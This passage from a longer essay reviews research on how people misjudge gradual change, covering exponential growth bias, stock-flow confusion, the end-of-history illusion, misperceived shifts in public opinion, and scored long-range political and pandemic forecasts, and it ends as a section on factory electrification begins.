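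A few experiments cover periods long enough to bear on slow change. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years, so they grossly underestimated the balance at retirement. A single deposit earning 5% a year grows sevenfold in 40 years, but it would only triple if growth were linear.

*Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended linear trends precisely and with almost no bias, but underestimated exponential trends when the data were noisy. A logarithmic scale, on which steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, reduced this error, but such scales can cause other mistakes. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people misread the small marks on a logarithmic axis, and in one task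 they overestimated growth on a logarithmic scale but underestimated it on a linear scale.

Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) that people judge growth considerably better when it is shown as falling numbers instead of rising ones, as when a graph of population growth shows land per person. Even then, only about a quarter of participants who saw numbers gave answers that met the statistical standard. People also seem to have little idea of when they need help. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) reports experiments in which the amount participants would pay for help with the arithmetic was barely related to how much it would have helped them.

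A low forecast of growth is not always a mistake. Schonger and Sele point out that most real growth eventually runs into limits, so a curve that levels off may describe the long run better. For example, no more than 100% of firms can adopt a tool. If a researcher states that cases will grow by 26% a day for 30 days, an answer of 15,000 is wrong. But someone who sees only the early part of a rising curve may reasonably expect it to flatten.

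The error is also larger when total growth is larger. At 26% a day for 30 days, a straight-line estimate is less than 1% of the correct total. In the earlier example of an industry growing by 3% a year for thirty years, it is 78%. Exponential growth bias should therefore affect forecasts of the cost of computing much more than forecasts of the number of retired people. It may be one reason forecasters have underestimated AI benchmark progress, though a score capped at 100% cannot grow exponentially for long.

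### Confusing a rate with a total

Some people misjudge a total even when it involves no compounding. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) showed 173 students on a graduate course at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. All the students had taken calculus. The researchers asked when the most people entered, when the most people left, and when the store was fullest and emptiest.

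More people entered than left until minute 13, and more left than entered after that, so the store was fullest at minute 13. The students could have seen this without calculating anything, because the two lines on the graph crossed there. About 95% correctly read off when the most people entered and when the most left, but 56% were wrong about when the store was fullest and 69% about when it was emptiest. The typical wrong answer for the fullest moment was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. The crowd was growing fastest then, but it kept growing until minute 13.

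The researchers call this mistake the correlation heuristic: people expect a total to follow the same pattern as the flow that feeds it. They tested several simpler explanations. People did not do significantly better when the graph had fewer data points, or when the problem was about a bathtub or two cars. Undergraduates who could leave up to an hour early by answering correctly did no better than others. In a very easy version, ten people entered an empty store every minute and five left, and 37 students wrote down how many were inside after each of the first five minutes. Eighteen got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

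*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the graphs may have hidden what people understood. But Cronin and colleagues had also tried tables and written descriptions, and 51% of the people who saw these knew when the store was fullest, compared with 61% of those who saw graphs, so it is hard to blame graphs alone. The share who answered this question correctly did vary widely, from 8% in one group of undergraduates to 69% among MIT students who saw a bar chart.

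This mistake may matter more for institutions than exponential growth bias does, because many institutions change as new people gradually replace old ones. Its direction depends on whether the flow is rising or falling. Cronin and colleagues point to national debt, which keeps rising as long as there is a yearly deficit, even a shrinking one. Likewise, the employer in the example cuts 20 clerical posts in the first year and 11 in the thirtieth. Someone who hears that the cuts have nearly halved may think the clerical staff is recovering, when it is smaller than ever.

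The error goes the other way when a flow changes suddenly. If every law school began to teach a new subject this year, and new graduates replaced 3% of lawyers each year, 14% of lawyers would have studied it after five years and 60% after thirty. People who expect the profession to resemble its newest members would greatly overestimate the change at first and still overestimate it three decades later.

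### From weather and graphs to institutions

These experiments all gave people the relevant numbers, but to track change in an institution, somebody first has to decide what to count. Clerical jobs are easy to count, but if an employer renames half its clerks "coordinators", its records will show a steep fall in clerical work that never happened. Nobody keeps an annual record of how patiently judges treat people who have no lawyer, or of how much junior staff learn from senior colleagues. People probably judge such changes less accurately than they judge a graph, but researchers cannot measure the difference without a record to compare the judgements against.

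Of these findings, Liu's about yes-or-no data probably applies best to social change, because many social facts are yes-or-no, such as whether a town still has a bank or whether a law permits divorce. People may notice a gradual change only when it alters one of these facts, and then date the whole change to that year. In year 15, the employer cuts 15 posts, fewer than in any year before. But the college closes its office-skills course that same year, so the townspeople may conclude that office work has suddenly collapsed.

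The five-year fading that Moore and colleagues found is less likely to apply to courts and schools. People experience the weather every day, so they can constantly revise their idea of what is normal. Most people seldom enter a court, and someone who last saw a classroom at 16 may still picture schools as they were then. If that person learned what schools are like now, the old baseline would make the change seem larger.

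When people cannot detect a gradual trend, their beliefs may also shape how they judge it. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of Floridians in which many people could not detect a five-year rise in temperature, and in which personal beliefs and party affiliation influenced their sense of risk more than the temperature did. Politics probably influences people's judgements even more on matters that, unlike temperature, have no agreed measure, such as the quality of schooling or the fairness of courts.

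## Surveys comparing believed and actual change in people and in society

Researchers can check people's beliefs about changes they have lived through against two kinds of records. Panel studies track how individuals change by questioning the same people every few years, and pollsters have asked the American public some of the same questions for about half a century.

### The end-of-history illusion

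*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 and concludes that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. In the largest study, 7,519 people filled in a short personality questionnaire describing themselves as they were. Half then answered it again as they would have ten years earlier, and half as they expected to ten years later. The researchers measured the gap between each person's two sets of answers, ignoring whether a trait had gone up or down. They then compared the change people predicted with the change recalled by people ten years older, so that 30-year-olds' predictions of how much they would change by 40 were set against 40-year-olds' memories of how much they had changed since 30. The people looking back reported more change, by a similar margin at all ages.

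The same thing happened with values, such as the importance of success or security, and with preferences, such as a favourite food or best friend, though in both cases the gap was smaller among older people. The researchers also thought that the illusion costs people money. In a study of 170 people, one group would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while another group would pay $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago within the next week.

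Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, found several weaknesses in this evidence. People who remember an old favourite band know how its later albums turned out, so the two prices are hard to compare. More importantly, nobody had measured the participants ten years earlier. If they remembered more change than had occurred, that would explain the gap, and their predictions might be accurate.

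To check whether people remembered their past personalities accurately, Quoidbach and colleagues compared their results with Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a study in which 3,808 adults took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change at all. In the researchers' own survey, agreement was 0.51 between people's current and recalled personalities, and 0.65 between their current and predicted ones. People therefore seemed to recall about the right amount of change but to predict too little. However, MIDUS used a different questionnaire, and its participants were Americans, whereas the researchers had recruited theirs through the website of a French television programme.

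Jarrett's other main objection was that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a person's extraversion score is equally likely to rise by 2 points, fall by 2 points or stay the same. The best single guess is no change, which will be wrong by 1.33 points on average, while a guess of +2 will be wrong by 2 on average. If a thousand such people all make the best guess, they will predict no change and then move up or down by an average of 1.33 points, so they will appear to suffer from an illusion even though none of them reasoned badly.

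To deal with this, Quoidbach and colleagues had asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". People could answer that without knowing the direction of the change, and the gap remained. But the question is too vague for any record to show whether the answers were right.

Some of the difference between past and future change may also be real. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* reports that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the previous ten years, but expected neither trait to change over the next ten. These beliefs roughly match how the traits develop on average.

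### Checking the predictions

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, compared people's predictions with what happened. In their data, 2,390 MIDUS participants rated their lives from 0 to 10, predicted their rating in ten years' time, and rated their lives again about nine years later. About 38% had predicted the right amount of change, 36% had expected too little and 26% too much. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people had either been accurate or expected too much change. It is equally true that most had either been accurate or expected too little, and expecting too little was the more common error.

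Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that averages had misled Harris and Busseri. They pointed out that the average height of all the lifts in a skyscraper hardly varies, although each lift is constantly moving. When they analysed the same survey person by person, they found that ratings had changed by more than people predicted.

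Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, repeated this analysis on their own sample and got a similar result. People's ratings had changed by 0.97 points on average, and they had predicted a change of 0.82. But Busseri and Harris thought it also mattered whether ratings rose or fell. Participants in their thirties, forties and fifties had expected too much improvement, and those in their seventies too much decline.

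A gap of 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10 is small, and some of it may not come from an illusion. People who are unsure whether their lives will get better or worse should predict less change than will occur, as in the example of extraversion. Mood probably also affects people's ratings of their lives a little. People gave their current and predicted ratings on the same day, so a bad mood could lower both and barely affect the predicted change. The ratings that measured actual change were nine years apart, and a bad mood on either day would have added to the difference.

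The evidence that people underestimate change is better for personality. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, on average across the population. Participants thought that the five main personality traits changed less than nearly everything else. The researchers also analysed eight panel studies covering 166,971 people in four countries, and found that these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often more. This comparison doesn't depend on memory or on people's opinion of themselves. But the misconception seemed to be specific to personality, which suggests that people have a mistaken theory of personality rather than a general tendency to underestimate change.

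### Why this says little about societies

All of these studies concern individuals. Jarrett wondered in 2013 whether people would make the same mistake about human culture in general, and none of the later research on personality or life satisfaction answers that question. Individuals and societies can also change quite independently. For example, the MIDUS participants' average rating of their lives barely changed across three surveys over almost twenty years (7.91, 7.98 and 7.94), although the typical person's rating moved by about a point between one survey and the next.

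Conversely, public opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, as one generation replaces another. Suppose that 2% of voters die each year and the same number of young people replace them. If 40% of the voters who die supported a reform and 80% of the new voters support it, support rises by 0.8 percentage points a year, or 8 points in a decade. Every voter could correctly predict that their own opinion would stay the same and still be surprised by the result of a referendum.

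Quoidbach and colleagues suggested in 2013 that people find it hard to imagine how they will change, and mistake this difficulty for a sign that change is unlikely. This explanation could also apply to societies. Their other suggestion, that people like themselves as they are and are reluctant to think they will change, would hardly apply to someone who dislikes the society they live in. The researchers could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

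### What people think the public used to believe

Mastroianni and Dana (2022) studied beliefs about society directly in *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*. As Mastroianni describes in Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, they first asked 150 people to name social topics on which American opinion had changed over the past fifty years. They then found 51 questions on these topics that pollsters had put to national samples at least twice, ten or more years apart. Finally, they showed 943 people 20 questions each and asked them to estimate the results of the earliest and latest polls.

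Participants on average overestimated the change on 29 of the 51 questions (57%) and underestimated it on 10. They got the direction wrong on another 10, which included seeing a change where there had been none and missing a change that had occurred. They were right on only two. Dekom (2022), in *Perceptions*, quotes a summary from Yale that includes some of these figures.

| Question | Believed change | Actual change |
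|---|---|---|
| Would vote for a woman as president | 32% to 70% | 74% to 96% |
| Would vote for a Black president | 32% to 74% | 85% to 97% |
| Supports a ban on assault weapons | 41% to 56% | 58% to 48% |

Mastroianni expected older people to be more accurate because they had lived through more of the period, but young and old people were equally biased, however far back the question went. This is a problem for applying shifting baselines to public opinion, which would imply that people who were adults in the 1970s judge that decade more accurately than people born later. Wishful thinking also explained little, because people who held an opinion and people who rejected it made nearly the same mistakes.

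Mastroianni and Dana think people rely on a stereotype of a very conservative past. They tested this in a second survey by also asking participants which answer to each question was more liberal. Participants overestimated how far opinion had moved in the liberal direction, especially on questions they considered partisan. For the question about a woman president, their estimate was 26 points too low for 2010 and 42 points too low for the 1970s, so they overestimated the change by 16 points.

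The stereotype has some basis. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* notes that American opinion has moved in the liberal direction on a wide range of moral issues over the last 40 to 50 years. But the stereotype doesn't explain every error. Participants thought that Americans had become more hostile to immigrants, when attitudes had actually improved. Mastroianni suspects that people took Donald Trump's election in 2016 as evidence of what the public wanted. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck found a similar pattern when they surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2015. People's own support had not changed, but they now thought other people were more supportive.

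Such mistakes can affect what people want a government to do. Mastroianni and Dana asked people to imagine that half the public wanted to abolish the death penalty. Participants thought Congress would be more justified in abolishing it if support had risen from 33% than if support had fallen from 67%.

People may not have done as badly as the results suggest. Each question had about 370 respondents, enough for a fairly small error to count as a bias. Some people may also have told pollsters in the 1970s that they would vote for a woman when they would not have. The survey asked participants what the polls had found, so 32% was the wrong answer, but it may have been closer to what Americans privately thought.

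The choice of topics is a bigger problem for studying slow change. The 51 questions covered topics on which people already believed opinion had changed. If opinion on another topic had shifted a long way without anyone noticing, nobody would have named it, so it would not have been included. The survey could therefore detect exaggerated change much more easily than unnoticed change.

### Good on direction, poor on amounts

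Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, think that Mastroianni and Dana expected ordinary people to be as precise as pollsters. They reanalysed Mastroianni and Dana's survey data together with two datasets of their own, with 2,236 participants in all. In one of the added surveys, people only had to say whether support for an opinion had gone up or down over the last 40 years, and whether by more or less than 15 points, without estimating percentages.

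In each of the three datasets, the correlation between believed and actual change was about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Of the participants who thought an opinion had changed, 70% on average were right about the direction, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They did particularly well on opinions that had changed a lot.

Both papers can be right because their standards for judging the same answers differ. On the question about a woman president, participants believed that support had risen by 38 points, when it had risen by 22. Mastroianni and Dana count this as an error, since the estimate is 73% too large. Vartanova and colleagues count it as a success, since support did rise, and by more than most people would call a slight change. A correlation is also unaffected if people exaggerate every change in the same proportion. If participants had doubled all 51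 changes, the correlation would have been a perfect 1 even though every nonzero estimate would have been wrong.

Vartanova and colleagues also think that people can rank changes by size. The table partly supports this. Participants correctly thought that opinion had changed more on having a woman or a Black president than on assault weapons, but they thought the largest change was on a Black president, when it was on a woman.

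A high correlation is weak evidence that people can rank the changes, because knowing the directions is enough to produce one. Suppose support rose by 10, 20 and 30 points on three questions and fell by 10, 20 and 30 on three others. Someone who knows only the directions and guesses a rise or fall of 15 points every time achieves a correlation of 0.93. People may not need to know much about particular issues to get the directions right, either. Someone who assumes that the past was more conservative in every way will often be right about the direction, so the stereotype that Mastroianni and Dana blame for people's errors may also explain some of their correct answers.

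People may be worse at judging the direction of change in matters other than opinion. In *Perceiving Change in Uncertain Times*, Diep (2025) asked 644 Americans how 13 aspects of society, including unemployment, violent crime and charitable giving, had changed during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Most participants got the direction right for only five of them, and their answers were too pessimistic overall. One pandemic year is a poor guide to how people perceive change over decades, since the changes may have been small or temporary. But Diep cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that people overlook how far old hardships such as infant mortality have declined. If Pinker is right, people can miss a very large change that took generations while exaggerating smaller changes in opinion.

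### Exaggerating small changes and underestimating large ones

Vartanova and colleagues found that people tend to underestimate the fastest changes in opinion. Support for same-sex marriage, for example, rose more than participants thought. Mastroianni and Dana's participants likewise underestimated the change in attitudes to interracial marriage. In 1990, between 40% and 50% of Americans said they would oppose a close relative marrying someone who was Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the figure has since fallen below 10%.

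People would make errors of this kind if they had only a rough idea of how much opinions usually change. If they guessed 20 points for every issue, their guess would be far too high for concern about climate change, which rose from 61% of Americans in 1990 to 65% in 2019, and too low for interracial marriage, where the change was more than 30 points. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants also exaggerated the 22-point change in opinion on a woman president. But it means people may overestimate most social changes and still underestimate the few that transform a society.

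People exaggerate slow changes in public opinion more often than they overlook them. This could distort their expectations of the future. Someone who believes that the share of people willing to vote for a woman rose from 32% to 70% might expect it to rise by another 20 or 30 points, when it had already reached 96% and could rise by only 4 more.

That person would have made a bad forecast by extending a trend they had misremembered. But remembering the trend accurately might not have been enough to make a good one, since Vartanova and colleagues note that even social scientists find social change very difficult to predict.

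## Long-range forecasts of society that have been scored

People have published forecasts of society for generations. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy, covers forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and its main finding is that we can learn very little from them about accuracy. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts.

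### Why most old forecasts have no score

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate these would be. Another forecast was for wide access to a central store of data between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people, millions or billions.

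Other forecasts are precise enough to score. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion. Even when a forecast is precise, the available records may not measure exactly what it predicted. A forecast from 1967 said that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from the age of 15.

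Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. If half of a person's predictions come true, that is a good record if they gave each a 50% chance but a poor one if they gave each 90%. There is usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, which makes it hard to tell whether the correct ones took any skill. Anyone could correctly predict, for example, that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Most forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their predictions. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the people behind the best-known long-range studies nor their funders ever went back to see how the forecasts had turned out.

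Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of at least 400 old forecasts, but it did not help much. The study treated every forecast as a claim about roughly when something would first happen, which works for forecasts of inventions but not for forecasts of employment rates. The Good Judgment Project, the best-known modern research on forecasting, avoids most of these problems, but most of its forecasts looked only one to six months ahead.

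### The Brier score

Scoring a forecast requires a probability, a clear outcome and a rule for comparing them. The usual rule is the Brier score:

(f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster in 1997 gave a 70% chance that Pakistan would declare itself a nuclear power within five years. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. Without a test, it would have been (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

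Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of a Pakistani test is 70% and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Claiming to be certain would give 0 if Pakistan tested and 1 if it did not, for an expected score of 0.30.

When events are rare, however, a good Brier score is easy to get. If 12 countries out of 100 acquire nuclear weapons, someone who forecasts 0% for every country scores 0.12 without knowing anything about any of them. A Brier score therefore means little until we compare it with the score of a simple rule like this one.

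### Nuclear weapons and borders

In the 1980s and 1990s the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of forecasts from political experts. Most covered the next five years or less, but a small part of the project involved forecasts for 10 and 25 years ahead. In 2015 Tetlock wrote, in a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". By 2022 the 10- and 25-year forecasts from his project could be checked.

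Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts about what they call slow-motion variables, for which change is rare but not extremely rare. They required that between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years. These variables are slow in a different way from the shrinking clerical staff. A country tests its first nuclear bomb on a particular day, but such first tests happen infrequently.

In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list. They also answered 40 questions, each about whether one country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Most forecasters spent about an hour on the nuclear questions.

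Three countries on the lists later declared themselves nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so 5 of the 42 questions (12%) ended in a declaration over 25 years. On borders, 9 of the 40 questions (23%) ended in a change. The table gives average Brier scores, and its first column of figures shows the score for answering 0% to every question.

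| Question and horizon | Always 0% | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three horizons, the proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and the non-experts, who were well-educated generalists, averaged 0.057. On borders, the experts did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance). At 10 and 25 years, both groups beat the always-0% rule on both subjects. They also beat a rule that gave every country a probability equal to the share of countries that did change, which nobody could have known at the time.

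In their 25-year forecasts, proliferation experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, experts gave 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to those that did not, and non-experts gave 41% and 14%.

Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that expertise helped with nuclear weapons because the subject is technical. Someone who follows Iran's nuclear programme in the newspapers is likely to misread its progress and think a bomb is easier to build than it is. Border disputes are more common and need less technical knowledge, so an attentive reader can judge them about as well as a specialist. The errors fit this explanation. When non-experts thought it more likely than not that a country would acquire nuclear weapons, they were wrong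 45% of the time, compared with 23% for experts. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea held its first test nine years later.

Errors increased with the horizon on both subjects, and about 2.5 times faster on borders (0.005 a year against 0.002). Border errors grew partly because more borders changed. Five of the 40 border questions had ended in a change by 2007, and nine had by 2022, so the error from always forecasting 0% also rose, from 0.10 to 0.23. Border forecasters made about three-fifths as much error as that rule at five years and about two-thirds as much at 25, so relative to the rule they got only slightly worse. Tetlock and colleagues also extended their curves and projected that after a little more than fifty years, border forecasts would be no better than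 answering 50% to every question, but three horizons are not much to fit a curve to.

### Too high on weapons, too low on borders

On average, the forecasters expected too many countries to acquire nuclear weapons and too few borders to change. The table shows the average forecast minus the share of cases that changed, in percentage points.

| Horizon | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +2 | −3 |
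| 10 years | 0 | −1 |
| 25 years | +6 | −3 |

The researchers call only the five-year shortfall on borders statistically significant, although their margin of error for 25 years also excludes zero.

Neither direction is secure, because one event could have changed either result considerably. If Iran had tested a nuclear weapon by 2013, the test would have counted in both the 1988 and 1997 forecasts. Seven of the 42 nuclear questions, instead of five, would have ended in a change, and the 25-year excess would have fallen from 6 points to about 1. If Scotland had voted for independence in 2014, the shortfall on borders would have grown from 3 points to more than 5.

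Much of the error was scatter among the forecasters. The average of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than most of the individuals were, and averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. We would expect this if people were wrong in different directions and their mistakes partly cancelled.

### Did the forecasters compound the risk?

The researchers also checked whether each person's three answers were consistent. They used the five-year forecast to calculate what the longer ones would be if the risk stayed constant. For example, a 20% chance over five years compounds to 36% over ten and 67% over twenty-five. Simply adding the five-year chances would give 40% and 100%.

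On average, the forecasters' answers differed by 8 percentage points from the results of the compounding formula and by 10 from the results of simple addition. Most of those who started at 10% or higher raised their forecasts by too little. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula.

This test provides little information about most of the answers, because 65% of the probabilities were zero. The scale had steps of 10 percentage points, and the researchers had told people to answer 0% if they thought the probability was nearer to 0% than to 10%. Someone who thought a country had a 4% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within five years therefore had to answer 0%. Over 25 years, a 4% chance compounds to about 18%, but the recorded 0% stays at 0%. If that person sensibly answered 20% for the longer period, that answer would count as a large error.

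The 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons were too high, although raising forecasts too little for longer horizons should also make them too low. Most of the candidate countries never acquired weapons, and small probabilities assigned to many such countries add up. Non-experts' average forecast for countries that did not acquire weapons rose from 5% at five years to 13% at 25.

### How far to trust these results

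The study is small. Its forecasters included only four proliferation experts in 1988, and eleven proliferation experts and nine border experts in 1997. The researchers scored 126 nuclear questions over the three horizons. The events asked about happened in only ten cases, all resulting from the decisions of three governments. Pakistan's tests account for five of the ten, so an expert who happened to be right about Pakistan in 1997 was counted as right three times.

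Luck can also determine which group scores better. In 1997 the researchers asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Proliferation experts said 11% on average and the others said 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. The researchers calculated that the experts would have scored worse than everyone else if there had been a nuclear war, even though their reasoning would have been the same.

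Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose questions on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of success. Their results show that some 25-year political forecasts are informative, which many sceptics had doubted, but we cannot infer from them what share of all political questions can be usefully forecast that far ahead.

Poast's main objection is that yes-or-no questions are the wrong thing to score, because a good theory usually produces conditional forecasts, which describe what will happen if something else happens first. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability and war, on the assumption that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and the Western and Central European powers did not return to instability and war. Poast therefore thinks the forecast was quite accurate. It would be safer to say that it can't be scored,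 because a conditional forecast can only be right or wrong when its condition is met.

### Forecasting gradual changes of opinion

Public opinion on moral issues often changes gradually, by about one percentage point a year. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* compared two ways of forecasting American opinion on 63 issues in 2018, using only polls up to an earlier year. One assumed no change, and the other extended each issue's past trend.

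Extending the trend gave more accurate forecasts than assuming no change, whatever the starting year. From 2010, the typical error was about 5.3 percentage points with the trend and 6.7 with no change. From 2016, it was about 2.5 with the trend and 2.9 with no change. The trend was more useful over eight years than over two because a gradual change is at first hard to distinguish from random variation in the polls, but becomes clearer as it accumulates.

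The researchers also tried predicting opinion from arguments. They asked people which general arguments, such as that somebody suffers harm or unfair treatment, could support each side of an issue. They expected opinion to move towards the side with more of the arguments that both liberals and conservatives accept. For forecasts starting in 2010, this reduced the typical error to about 4.5 points. But they ran the survey about arguments years after 2010, so the answers may have reflected changes of opinion that the method was supposed to predict.

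In a fairer test, the researchers published their forecasts before seeing the next poll, which took place mainly in early 2021. Forecasts based on the arguments got the direction of change right on 68% of 60 issues, and those based on past trends did so on 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Both methods had slightly smaller errors than a forecast of no change. Some of the largest errors concerned the police, the treatment of African Americans, and free speech for people who advocate a military takeover. George Floyd's murder and the attack on the Capitol had put these issues in the news. The pollsters had also switched from in-person interviews to an online survey during the pandemic, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Some of the apparent change in opinion may therefore be due to a change in who responded.

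### One-year forecasts during the pandemic

The largest tests of social scientists as forecasters cover only one, unusual year. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports on 86 teams that forecast twelve measures of American society month by month from May 2020. The measures included life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarisation, and several kinds of racial and gender bias. Every team received 39 months of past data.

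The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those from three simple methods: the average of the past data, a straight line fitted to it, and a random walk, which starts from the latest figure and adds random steps like those seen before. The scientists beat all three on only one of the twelve measures. On eight of the twelve, they did no better than 802 members of the public who had seen the same data. In a second round, which began in November 2020 with 120 teams and six more months of data, the scientists beat all three methods on five measures.

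For many measures, the teams in the first round predicted too little change. They seem to have stayed close to the most recent figures, which came from before the worst of the pandemic. Several measures jumped away from their normal level and then drifted back towards it, and so towards the forecasts. As a result, the forecasts for the first six months were less accurate than those for the next six, the reverse of what usually happens.

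Teams that used past data did better than those relying on theory or intuition, and simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. Teams whose members had published research on a topic were slightly more accurate about it, but more confident teams were not more accurate. *When expert predictions fail* (2024), a later review, finds no conclusive evidence that subject expertise improves forecasts of social change.

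Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, tested the quick opinions that psychologists give to journalists. In the spring of 2020 they asked 717 scientists, most of them psychologists, and 394 other Americans how much various aspects of American life would change. On the ten aspects with reliable figures after six months, including depression, loneliness, trust and violent crime, the scientists had predicted the right direction 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. After a year, with figures for only five, they were right 35.1% of the time. The other Americans did about as well as the scientists.

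On four of the ten six-month questions, the scientists got the direction right significantly more often than chance. On three of those four, they overestimated the size of the change. On depression, 89% were right after six months, but only 9% were right after a year. Such reversals may have occurred because the predictions were about change since April or May 2020, when much of the country was in lockdown, and a return to normal after a bad start counts as an improvement.

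Later in 2020 the researchers asked a new group of scientists how things had changed over the previous six months. These scientists got the direction of change right only 51.9% of the time. The unpredictability of the pandemic cannot be the only reason for the bad forecasts, because scientists were also bad at noticing changes that had already happened in things like loneliness and trust.

The two studies found opposite errors in the same country in the same year. The Forecasting Collaborative's teams mostly expected too little change, and Hutcherson's psychologists often expected too much. This may be because the teams had a graph of the past and the psychologists did not. A forecaster who can see that a figure has barely moved for three years will hesitate to predict a jump, but one who has only a slider running from a 50% fall to a 50% rise, and a strong sense that a pandemic must change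 everything, may not. People who estimated past changes of opinion from memory also exaggerated them more often than not.

### Which slow changes have proved predictable

The length of the horizon seems to matter less than what people are forecasting. Proliferation experts could tell fairly well which countries were likely to acquire nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, while social scientists struggled to predict Americans' mood over the next twelve months. A nuclear programme needs years of work and a lasting motive, and both are visible long before the first test. Changes in moral opinion also have persistent causes, so their past direction is a useful guide for at least several years. Border changes are harder to predict, though forecasters still knew something about them. Forecasts of how society would respond to a sudden shock were the least accurate.

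These subjects are quite narrow. None of the studies scored forecasts of how courts, schools, firms or families would change over 25 years, and such changes would have been much harder to put as yes-or-no questions. They may be about as predictable as moral opinion if they come from causes like an ageing population, but the pandemic may be a better comparison if they depend on the responses of many organisations to something new.

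The forecasters did not consistently underestimate change. Their 25-year forecasts were too high for nuclear weapons and too low for borders, and their one-year forecasts also erred in both directions. These forecasts are only a loose test of Amara's law, which is about technologies, but they cover short and long horizons with the same people and the same questions. On nuclear weapons, the forecasters overestimated change most at 25 years, when they should have underestimated it according to the law. On borders, they underestimated change at all three horizons, including the shortest.

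## What earlier technologies did to society, and what people had expected

The history of technology should be a more direct test of Amara's law than forecasts of wars and borders, provided a dated record shows what someone expected a technology to do to society. Such records are hard to find, and later writers tend to quote the amusing ones.

### Factory electrification

In most American factories of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this forced manufacturers to place their machines in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire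 room.

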